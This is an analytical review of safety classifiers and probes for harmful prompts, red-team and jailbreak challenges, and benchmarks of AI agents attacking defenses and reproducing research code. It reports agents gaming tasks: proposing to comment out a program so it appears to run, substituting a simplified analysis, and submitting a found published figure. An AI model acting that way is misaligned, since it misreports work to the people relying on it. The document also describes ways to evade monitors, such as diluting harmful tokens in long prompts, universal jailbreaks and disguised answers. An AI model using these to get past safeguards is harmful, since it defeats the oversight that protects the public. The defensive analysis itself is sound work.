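
The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If token j has activations xⱼ and the weights are w, its score is sⱼ = w · xⱼ. The probe then has to combine the scores of all n tokens into one score for the prompt. Two obvious choices are:

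mean = (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ

maximum = maxⱼ sⱼ

Suppose harmless tokens score −1, harmful ones score +5, and the detector flags any prompt with a mean score above 0. A 200-token prompt with 100 harmful tokens has a mean of +2, so the detector flags it. If an attacker pastes the same 100 harmful tokens into a million-token prompt of otherwise ordinary code, the mean drops to −0.9994 and the prompt gets through. The maximum token score is +5 in both cases.

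The maximum has the opposite weakness. Suppose each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above 0. A harmless prompt of 200 tokens would then set off a false alarm 0.02% of the time, and a harmless prompt of a million tokens would do so 63% of the time.

One compromise is to average the scores over every run of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest average. A run with one stray +5 and nine scores of −1 averages −0.4, so it raises no alarm, while a run of ten harmful tokens scoring +5 each still averages +5.

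An attention probe instead learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but harmless tokens can still outweigh harmful ones in a long prompt. Even if each harmful token in the million-token prompt counted 1,000 times as much as a harmless one, the weighted average would be about −0.45, and the probe would still let the prompt through.

### Google's probes on long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The harmless training examples included ordinary traffic from one Google product and security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous data breach worked. The training data also included synthetic multi-turn conversations and short attacks that security experts had selected and labelled.

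The team trained most of the probes without long prompts because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the training chips, and working around this made training 22 times as expensive.

Each test set differed from the training data, which researchers call a distribution shift. The ordinary short prompts came from a different Google product and were all about coding. For the long prompts, the team put a request before, inside or after code from GitHub. Other tests used published jailbreaks, conversations that gradually turned malicious, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

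| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 14.15% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 35.50% |
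| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 20.65% |

The mean probe missed 13.69% of short attacks but nearly all of the long ones. The plain attention probe also missed most long attacks. (The paper attributes this design's trouble with long prompts to false alarms at one point, but in its results the attention probe raised none on long prompts.)

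The moving-average design came from earlier research at Anthropic. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. In Google's tests, the moving-average design caught long attacks but flagged too many harmless prompts, including 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. That test set was probably small, since all the reported rates are consistent with a total of 61 conversations.

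Google's team built two kinds of replacement. MultiMax finds the highest token score under each of several sets of learned weights and adds up these maxima. One version missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, which is a risk of relying only on maxima. The team selected the other design, which combines an attention probe with windows of ten tokens, for further experiments. On long prompts, it came close to the attention probe trained on such prompts, without the extra resources needed for that training. The team also used AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs automatically, to try about 2,500 designs. The best of these also relied on maxima, and its overall result was statistically indistinguishable from that of the selected probe.

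Changing the probe's design did little to help it detect attacks that had been rewritten to evade it. The selected probe missed 42% of these attacks, compared with 43% for the plain attention probe. Better handling of long prompts fixes a failure caused by moving to a production system, but these misses come from attackers adapting. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

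### Thresholds and a second opinion

Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold by weighting the different kinds of mistakes. Because real attacks are rare, they weighted the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. They gave much less weight to false alarms on security questions that resemble attacks, since occasionally flagging one is tolerable.

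By this measure, the error was 6.18% for the mean probe, 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These totals are hard to check. Applying the stated weights to Flash's published error rates gives about 3.1% rather than 2.04%, perhaps because the team counted some test sets in several parts. The separate rates in the table are therefore safer to rely on.

The probe is over 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language model, so the team combined them in a cascade. The cascade uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sends uncertain cases to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, and a cascade could be more accurate than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the improvement in accuracy may be due to chance, but the saving is too large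 to be explained that way.

Google has since put probes for detecting cyberattack requests into versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this work, and they call the deployment successful. But the error rates they report come from test sets, so those rates don't measure how often the live probes flag a programmer's harmless request.

### Anthropic's prototype and the first usable version

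Anthropic began with a detector that was too strict to use. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained two classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each topic. To vary them, the team translated and paraphrased them and imitated known jailbreaks. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as it is generated and can stop it partway.

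The main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to almost any forbidden question in a field. These were the priority because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed the model answering all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of requests on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

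One report at first appeared to succeed, but the team traced it to an error in the code that delivered the answers. After the classifier flagged an answer, the user could still receive up to 128 more tokens. The classifier had worked correctly, so testing it alone would have missed the problem. Evtimov and colleagues found similar faults in the ordinary code around deployed image models.

To build a usable version, the team added many more harmless topics to the constitution, reset the thresholds and based the classifiers on a smaller model. This version guarded only against questions about chemical weapons. It raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

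The drop from 44% to 0.38% partly reflects the narrower subject. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 0.38% figure is also uncertain because it represents 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations. Anthropic later cited this increase in refusals as a drawback of this version, although its original post had said the increase was not statistically significant.

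People had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the usable version had only faced automated attacks. In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and challenged the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. About 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours in total trying. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

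The demo was easier to attack than a real service. Participants got feedback from an automatic grader on whether their answers were detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in a real service it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. Even so, the prototype's clean record did not carry over to the model that Anthropic put online.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts with two weaknesses of the earlier design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through a longer text, or get the model to answer in disguised language, which looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the question. The team therefore tried an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. It was harder to get past but used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers.

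To reduce compute, the team added a lightweight classifier that screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. In the final system, the screening classifier is a linear probe. The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Live traffic refused | Cost of the safeguards (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
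|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with probe | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues measured the last system's refusals in a shadow deployment, running it on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 without letting it affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

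They compare this 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. Their own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of requests, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, at least four in five refusals at the 0.05% rate would still be mistakes.

The evidence for greater robustness is also weaker than it looks. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. If the system were no better than the 2025 design, they would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The prizes and questions also changed between some of the rounds. A round without a universal jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. Nobody found one for the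 two-stage cascade in the official program, but experts working outside it did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

The cost saving is much more certain. If the 2025 design still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the final system would add less than 1%.

Anthropic also had to decide how to combine its probe's token scores. A training label applies to a whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. If half of the conversations with the same opening turn harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% for that opening, even though nothing in it is dangerous. Anthropic changed the training so that tokens the probe scores as harmless have little influence. It also averaged the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token could not cause a refusal. Google's selected probe uses windows of ten tokens for much the same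 reason.

### Detectors on unfamiliar data

Most developers don't have a month of live traffic to test on. They usually combine public collections of attacks and harmless prompts, then train a detector on one part and test it on the rest. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts to examine how far such a test can be trusted.

Fomin measured the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. Linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. When Fomin instead trained each probe on all the collections but one and tested it on the one left out, the AUC fell to 0.912. For three other models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

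One possible reason for the drop is that a probe can learn to recognize which collection a prompt came from. Six of the collections contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a probe can often infer the label from the collection. DREBIN, the malware detector that partly learned which app store an app came from, had the same problem. A separate classifier identified a prompt's collection from its activations 89% of the time. Still, Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the drop, because removing 14 suspicious features from one kind of probe barely changed its AUC. The drop also appeared in collections that contain both attacks and harmless prompts.

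The results for individual collections are more worrying than the average. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't, though the two test samples differed somewhat. It caught 91% of the harmful requests in one collection and 43% in another. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none improved the overall result by more than 0.7 points.

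Ready-made detectors also made mistakes. At a stricter threshold, Fomin's probe flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, and Meta's LlamaGuard flagged 3.0%. LlamaGuard caught more plainly harmful requests than the probe (97% vs. 65%) but fewer indirect prompt injections (27% vs. 53%). In a service where one request in 10,000 is an attack, either detector would raise 300 or more false alarms for every attack.

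David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, found a way to recover part of the loss with little extra computation. They add a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify the message, read the activations at the end of the instruction, and then discard the instruction so that it doesn't affect the answer. On collections the probe had not been trained on, this raised the AUC by up to about four points and helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and collection. It also improved several of the probe designs from the Gemini study.

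Asking the model to sort messages into classes called "A" and "B" worked about as well as calling them "malicious" and "benign". The gain from the instruction was small for one of the three models, whose probes already did well. The instruction improves only how the probe ranks prompts, so a developer still has to find a threshold that suits the live traffic.

### What Google and Anthropic had to rebuild

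The basic methods carried over to the live service. Anthropic's successor system still trains its classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a constitution, and linear probes remained good enough to screen all of its traffic. The system also still uses a detector that needs little compute to decide when to run one that needs more.

Most of the rebuilding changed how the parts fit together and how the detectors treat harmless users. Google changed how its probes combine token scores, because real prompts can be thousands of times longer than the training examples. Anthropic rewrote its list of harmless topics, reset its thresholds and replaced the components that used the most compute. Only the exchange classifier was mainly a response to new attacks.

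The estimated compute saving was also smaller on live traffic. In Anthropic's cascade, a probe screens requests and sends some to a second classifier. On a collection of past attacks, this used 100 times less compute than running the second classifier on everything. On live traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of requests to the second classifier, which implies a saving of about 18 times if those requests were of typical length.

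Researchers outside these companies would struggle to do this rebuilding, because public test sets are too small to measure the low false alarm rates that a live service needs. A detector with a true false alarm rate of 0.05% would raise two or three false alarms on 5,000 harmless prompts. A detector with twice that rate would raise about five, so a single test could easily rank the two in the wrong order.

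## AutoAdvExBench: AI agents against 75 defense implementations

Before the photograph company relies on a defense, someone who understands it should try to break it, but few people can do this well. An AI agent might be a cheap substitute if it can work with the code researchers release. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether agents can do so on 75 implementations of defenses for image classifiers. Its developers, at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, include Carlini, who broke Sabre by hand.

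The agents broke most of the defenses that had been rewritten as teaching exercises, but few of those that researchers had released with their papers. Untidy code may be one reason, but the two groups differ in other ways too, and some of those differences probably matter as much.

A program can score the task without human judgement. The agent returns a set of changed images, and the program checks whether the changes are within the bound and how many of the images fool the defended model. Specialists also attack defenses themselves, so an agent that could circumvent them would be useful straight away. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences, even though the defenses' developers had already tried adaptive attacks.

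### From 612,495 papers to 51 implementations

The team began with almost all of the 612,495 papers uploaded to the preprint server arXiv in ten years. A simple statistical filter reduced these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked out 1,652 that might propose a defense. The team dropped papers with no link to code, reviewed the rest by hand, and kept 211.

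The team wanted the 211 to differ in ways that matter to an attacker, so it included only a few of the dozens of papers that propose variants of adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers train a model on attacked images so that it learns to classify them correctly. Many of the variants differ only in how the training works, so an attack on one would probably work on the others.

The team then tried to run the code, but most of it still did not work after a few hours of effort per defense. Some repositories needed very old libraries, and others lacked instructions for installing the software or training the model. The team could reproduce the defenses from only 46 of the 211 papers (22%). Olszewski and colleagues got 44% of the security artifacts they tested to run, but they drew on different papers and counted any artifact that ran, regardless of its output. The benchmark's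 developers stress that they are not calling the papers they could not reproduce wrong.

The 46 papers correspond to 40 repositories and 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defenses and outside researchers have reimplemented others. Sabre appears in three versions.

The other 24 implementations come from a self-study course that Carlini and a colleague wrote at Google in 2020. They are published defenses rewritten to be as simple and easy to analyse as possible. *AutoAdvExBench* calls this group "CTF-like", after capture-the-flag contests, in which security students solve prepared puzzles. It calls the other 51 "real-world", but its summary for general readers explains that they are all research code written for papers, and none is a company's production system.

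### What the agent had to do

For each defense, an agent can use the source code, a working version of the defended model, the perturbation bound and 1,000 images, and it can also have the paper. It must return 1,000 changed images that stay within the bound, which is 8/255 for colour photographs and 0.3 for handwritten digits. There is no limit on time, money or failed attempts.

The team built an agent that works through four steps, much as a human attacker would:

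1. **Forward pass.** The agent writes a function that takes an image as an array of numbers and returns the model's probability for each class. The released code may instead read image files from a folder and print an accuracy at the end, so the agent has to find the relevant parts and connect them.
2. **Differentiable version.** The agent makes sure that the program can calculate a gradient through the whole defense. If the defense rounds or compresses the image, the agent has to find a substitute for that step.
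3. **FGSM.** The agent makes a single move in the direction of the gradient, to check that the gradient helps an attacker at all.
4. **PGD.** The agent repeats the move many times in small steps and returns the resulting images.

The agent can read and write files, run any code it likes and check whether it has finished a step. An attack counts as successful if

robust accuracy < ½ × ordinary accuracy

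For a model that normally classifies 90% of the images correctly, an attack that leaves 44% correct counts as a success, while one that leaves 46% does not. Returning the original images unchanged leaves an average accuracy of 85.8%.

Dividing the work into steps made a large difference. When the team gave three models each defense's paper and code and asked for a complete attack, the models broke no defenses, even with eight attempts. When the models could run their attacks and correct errors up to 30 times, they broke three defenses in total. The team also adapted agents designed to fix software bugs, but these did little better because this task involved different kinds of errors.

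### The results of March 2025

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the exercises, breaking 18 of 24 (75%), but broke only 6 of the 51 research implementations. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 exercises (54%) and 11 research implementations (about 21%). The next table shows the number of research implementations on which each model completed each step.

| Step completed | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
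|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable version | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD (defense broken) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

The count for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is almost certainly six. The text, the table of steps and the separate results for each defense all give six, although a figure caption in the March preprint gives nine. The preprint reports the rate as 13%, but six of 51 is 11.8%. Someone may have divided by the number of papers (46) instead, which would give 13%.

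The preprint also reports that its strongest agent broke 14 research implementations, but the table lists 11. Judging by the separate results, 14 is roughly the number of implementations broken by at least one agent.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than its predecessor on the research code but worse on the exercises, and the preprint treats this reversal as a reason to test on both. The evidence is suggestive at best. On the research code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke all six defenses that its predecessor broke and five more. On the 24 exercises it broke five fewer, a gap that could be chance, and in most of its failures it seems to have produced no usable attack.

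Models that reason at length before acting generally did worse. Having o3-mini, a reasoning model, review Claude 3.5 Sonnet's work and give advice after every five actions also lowered the success rate. The preprint notes that reasoning models may need a differently designed agent, so the four-step procedure may partly explain the weaker results.

### Where the attacks failed

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 research implementations. Twenty of these failures came at the forward pass, before the attack itself began. Nine more came at the differentiable version, nine at FGSM and two at PGD.

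The forward pass caused half of the failures, and it is where one would expect untidy code to cause the most trouble. The most common problem, however, was that many defenses make complicated changes to the image in ordinary Python code, which the agent struggled to rewrite as array operations. That difficulty depends partly on how the researchers wrote the code and partly on what the defense does. With some randomized defenses, the agent wrote a correct version but didn't realise it was correct, because the outputs differed slightly each time.

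The later failures had more to do with security. At the second step, the agent usually got stuck on an operation that has no usable gradient. At the third, it sometimes had a nonzero but useless gradient. In one case, the agent wrapped the whole difficult operation and wrote its own gradient, which returned the sum of the image's pixels. That sum contains no information about which changes would fool the model. Sabre's misplaced wrapper had a similar effect.

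The failures at PGD came from gradient masking, and the agent never found the right remedy. Cleaner code would not have helped much here.

Sabre's results in the benchmark fit this explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the first version's accuracy from 99.8% to 3.1%, and reduced the accuracy of the entry labeled V3 from 87.9% to 18.6%. No agent broke V2. If V2 is the second public release, it is the version that rounded the pixels. The versions come from the same researchers and their code is probably about equally tidy, so the rounding is more likely than the state of the code to have stopped the agents.

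A rough calculation shows how much the first step could account for. Of the 31 implementations that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past the forward pass, it broke 11, or 35%. If it had completed the forward pass for all 51 and done equally well afterwards, it would have broken about 18. That would still be a much lower rate than the 54% it managed on the exercises. The real number might be lower, because a defense that is hard to run may also be hard to attack. (The counts for the middle steps are also somewhat subjective, since the team had to decide when a gradient was "useful". Only the final count is fully objective.)

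### Why the paper didn't help

In the team's early experiments, giving the agent the paper that explains the defense did not improve its results and sometimes made them worse. The agent usually got stuck on the code before the explanation could help. Tramèr and colleagues had also argued that human attackers learn more from a defense's code than from the paper's imperfect description of it.

Researchers had already broken some of the 51 defenses and published their attacks. Giving the agent the attack paper as well did not significantly improve its success rate, so a description of a working attack was not enough for the agent to carry it out. This also makes it less likely that the agents succeeded by remembering published attacks from their training data, though that risk grows as models get better at using what they know.

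One complaint about research code is that it lacks documentation. Providing the paper, which explains the defense at length, did not help, so a missing explanation of the idea was probably not the main obstacle. Practical documentation, such as comments showing which function to call and what it returns, could still have made the forward pass easier, but the team didn't test that.

Even an unreliable agent may be worth trying, since it is cheap. Model fees ranged from $0.51 per defense for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 for o1, and one computer with a single graphics processor was enough. If an agent breaks the defense the photograph company is considering, its engineers can confirm the result by running the returned images through the model. If the agent fails, they learn very little, because the agent may never have got the defense running in the required form.

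### Sixteen defenses in an old library

No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in version 1 of the TensorFlow library. In the logs, the agents repeatedly called functions that don't exist in that version and spent most of their time on the resulting errors. They had probably seen far more code for newer versions during training.

Outdated libraries are a largely separate problem from messy code, since even a carefully organized, well-commented program can use TensorFlow 1. Someone could address the library problem by giving the agent the old library's manual or moving the program to a current version, without reorganizing the code.

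If all 16 belong to the research group, as the preprint implies, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the other 35, or 31% instead of about 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 6 of the 35, or 17%. The old library therefore accounts for some of the difference between research code and exercises, particularly for the newer model, but most of the difference remains. The published totals don't show how many of the 16 failed at the forward pass. If most did, the old library may also explain much of the trouble at that step.

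This is also the result most likely to apply to production systems. Companies often run software for many years, so an agent that assumes the current version of a library will make the same kind of error in their code. This holds only while the agent knows little about old versions, which newer training could change.

### Opus 4 and what came after it

When the ICML conference published the benchmark in July 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* had results for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, and for an ensemble, which pools several agents:

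| | Exercises broken | Research implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble | 87% | 37% |

These percentages for research code also look like shares of 46 rather than 51, because no whole number out of 51 rounds to 30%, while 6, 14 and 17 out of 46 round to 13%, 30% and 37%. The difference has little effect on the comparison, but it is a reason not to treat a change of one or two points between the two versions as meaningful.

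Opus 4 broke only one more exercise than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but more than twice as many research defenses. By then, the exercises barely distinguished between the models, partly because a 75% success rate leaves little room for improvement. A company choosing an agent to test defenses would therefore learn more from the results on research code, even though success rates there are lower.

The size of the gap between exercises and research code also depends a good deal on the model. With essentially the same code, the gap was 62 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49 for Opus 4 and about 33 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

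There seem to be no published results for models from 2026. The project's own page of logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Given how quickly coding agents have improved, 37% is probably too low for current models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents improved on published methods for attacking language models when researchers gave them a maintained library of those methods and a script to score new ones. They did clearly worse without the library. Those agents had a different task and different targets, so their results can't be used to estimate how current models would score on AutoAdvExBench.

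### Are the exercises and the research code comparable?

AutoAdvExBench attributes the gap to the complications of real code. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 24 exercises and the 51 research implementations differ in more than their code.

Some of the research defenses may not be breakable under the benchmark's rule. The best agent's attack on TRADES, a form of adversarial training, reduced its accuracy to 57.2%, from 85.4% without an attack. Its accuracy would have to fall below 42.7% to count as broken. Even an expert might not get that far, because adversarial training has held up better than most defenses when other researchers have re-tested it. At least eight of the 51 research implementations appear to rely mainly on adversarial training, and no agent broke any of them. The course teaches students how to break defenses, so presumably most of its exercises have a weakness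 they can find.

If we leave out those eight and the 16 that use TensorFlow 1, and assume that the two groups don't overlap, 27 research implementations remain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of them (41%), compared with 54% of the exercises, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 6 (22%), compared with 75% of the exercises, which is still a very large gap. This calculation favors the agents, because it removes only defenses that they failed to break. But it does show that untidy code may explain rather little of the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while something about the research code clearly made a difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

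The benchmark also has fewer separate defenses than its 75 implementations suggest. Twenty-two of the 24 exercises form 11 pairs with the same ordinary accuracy to three decimal places, which suggests that many are the same defense written twice, perhaps for two different libraries. The four exercises that no agent broke make up two of these pairs. Seven of the research implementations come from a single project, and no agent produced an attack on any of them, so one obstacle in that project's code could have counted as seven failures. This repetition makes the percentages less certain than they would be with 75 independent defenses.

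The selection of the research code may have narrowed the gap. The team could only include code it managed to run, which ruled out nearly four fifths of the 211 papers. The remaining code is probably better documented, better maintained, or at least newer than the code that was excluded. The team had also installed the software and prepared a working model for each defense. An agent given a random repository would have to do that setup first and would probably do worse.

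A human baseline would help separate the difficulty of the defenses from the difficulty of the code. If experts took ten times as long on the research implementations as on the exercises, the research set would be harder for everyone. Experts have broken many such defenses, but nobody seems to have timed them on these 75.

### "Messier" but smaller

The preprint's list of limitations is more careful than its abstract. It states that research code does not represent production code. AutoAdvExBench argues that research code is harder for a language model to work with because it is messy and poorly documented, but easier because it is small, so neither kind of code is strictly harder overall.

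This is a reasonable guess, but the benchmark can't test it because it contains no production code. The measured comparison of repositories supports the point about size, at least for the largest company systems, more than the point about documentation.

Even if both points are true, they may not cancel out, because they affect different steps of the agent's work. Size mostly affects the search for the relevant code. The preprint's conclusion describes weaknesses buried under a thousand lines of irrelevant code, while a production system can have hundreds of thousands. Poor structure matters more once the agent has found the right file and must work out how to call the code. Neither has much effect on whether the agent recognizes a masked gradient, so production code could make the search harder without affecting this last step.

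The abstract and the summary for general readers claim more than the limitations support. The summary describes the research defenses accurately, but then says the results show how much harder it is to attack real systems than educational exercises. The photograph company's upload server is a real system in a way that none of the 51 implementations are. An outside attacker would not normally have the server's source code or a copy of its model, whereas the agents had both for the implementations they attacked.

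A better experiment would change one thing at a time. An engineer could tidy 20 of the research implementations without altering the defenses, and the same agent could attack each one before and after the cleanup. Moving the 16 TensorFlow 1 defenses to a current library would measure the effect of the library's age. Putting a defense that the agent has already broken inside a large application would measure the effect of size. The runs would cost a few dollars each, so most of the expense would be the engineer's time. The photograph company could run the size test on its own code by giving an agent first the defense's repository and then the whole upload server with the defense installed.

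## AI agents installing and reproducing research code

*AutoAdvExBench* installed each defense before an agent attacked it. If the photograph company gave an agent a link to a paper's repository, the agent itself would have to install the defense. Agents usually failed at this in 2024, but the best ones now nearly always succeed, at least with code that a person has already managed to run.

### One artifact, step by step

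*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how several agents handled the same set of R programs, which compare drugs and score the comparison against a standard drug classification. Each agent had the code, data and README, and had to report one score. The correct score was 0.4929241.

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the output and controls when the run ends. The team ran the same models in different scaffolds, so both the model and the scaffold vary across attempts.

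An agent begins by reading the instructions to find out which script to run and which software it needs. Without clear instructions, it has to work this out from the files. On one artifact, an agent missed a script one folder deeper than it had searched, and took its answer from an unrelated document about another dataset. Even good instructions don't always help. One agent ignored the version of R named in a README and lost more than half an hour as a result.

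The next step is to install the dependencies. The drug artifact's code relied on Bioconductor, a collection of R packages for biology, and the package versions conflicted. Claude Opus 4.5, in an open-source scaffold called OpenCode, resolved the conflicts one at a time. GPT-5.4, in the same scaffold, instead wrote a replacement for the one small definition it needed from the blocked package. Both then repaired code that no longer worked in version 4 of R, ran the whole analysis and got the right answer.

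In two other scaffolds, Opus 4.5 could not install a package and wrote its own simplified analysis instead. One version skipped data preparation and the other did it differently, and both gave wrong scores. This shortcut would be especially harmful when testing a defense like Sabre, which works by preparing the image before the classifier receives it. An agent that skipped this step would be attacking an undefended model, and might report that it had broken the defense.

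The drug data came with the code, but other artifacts require a download, and a dead link can make the task impossible. In one test of an image classifier's code, the data links pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted one of them, but it came from the wrong experiment. Submitting the right one would have looked like a successful reproduction.

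Running the code can take too long even when everything works. One agent estimated that training all 40 models for a paper would take more than ten days, so the agent and the researcher working with it used the paper's already-trained models instead.

Finally, the agent compares its output with the paper. The drug code produces four scores, and GPT-5.4 reported the wrong one in two of its attempts. Opus 4.6 calculated the right score in three scaffolds but each time submitted 0.493, the rounded value in a figure's legend. Nadgir and colleagues changed the grading to accept either value.

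An outdated library usually causes an error message, which gives the agent something to fix. But in one artifact, a detector ran without crashing under Python 3.12 with newer libraries, yet caught a different share of real cases than it had under the original Python 3.6. A defense's robust accuracy could change in the same way, even if nobody had altered the defense.

### An early agent on 311 security artifacts

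Heye and colleagues gave an agent 311 of the security artifacts that Olszewski and colleagues had tried by hand. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, although the paper's footnote links to the page for o4-mini, a different model. For each artifact, the agent had the paper, the code, any README, and a shell on a clean Linux system with graphics processors. It ran a command, read the output and tried again until the code worked or it had nothing left to try. Heye and colleagues mention no limit on steps or cost.

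The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Worked straight away for people | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reported success | 23 | 46 |
| Agent reported failure | 59 | 183 |

The agent set up 23 (28%) of the 82 artifacts that people had run using only the instructions. Many of the 59 failures happened because the test environment had no graphical desktop or specialized hardware. Some links led to an ordinary website instead of a code repository. In one case, the agent gave up because it couldn't use an interactive text editor, though a simple command would have made the same edit.

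The 46 reported successes are harder to interpret. Some may be real, because Olszewski and colleagues got more artifacts to run after up to an hour of repairs. Others may be programs that run without errors only because they do nothing. The agent once proposed this during development, by commenting out an entire program, and Heye and colleagues changed the prompt to prevent it. Someone would have to check the output of each of the 46 to know how many really worked.

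The full system, which first rates the paper's text and then runs the agent, was 72% accurate at judging whether an artifact runs. A program that always answered "no" would have been slightly more accurate, because 74% of the artifacts in that test did not run. The system is more useful for the working installations it produces and the error logs it leaves for a human reviewer when it fails.

### From 20% to 100% on CORE-Bench

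*CORE-Bench* (2024) tests agents on 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At its hardest level, an agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. When the benchmark came out, its developers' own agent scored 60% at the easiest level, and the top score at the hardest level was around 20%. Newer agents have done far better on the benchmark.

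The results since then depend as much on scaffolds and grading as on models:

| Version of the hardest level | Model | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent | 51% |
| Original | Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent | 42% |
| Original | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 78% |
| Original, corrected by hand | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | 95% |
| Revised, 2026 | GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | CORE-Agent | 51% |
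| Revised, 2026 | GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) | Codex CLI | 95% |
| Revised, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CORE-Agent | 100% |

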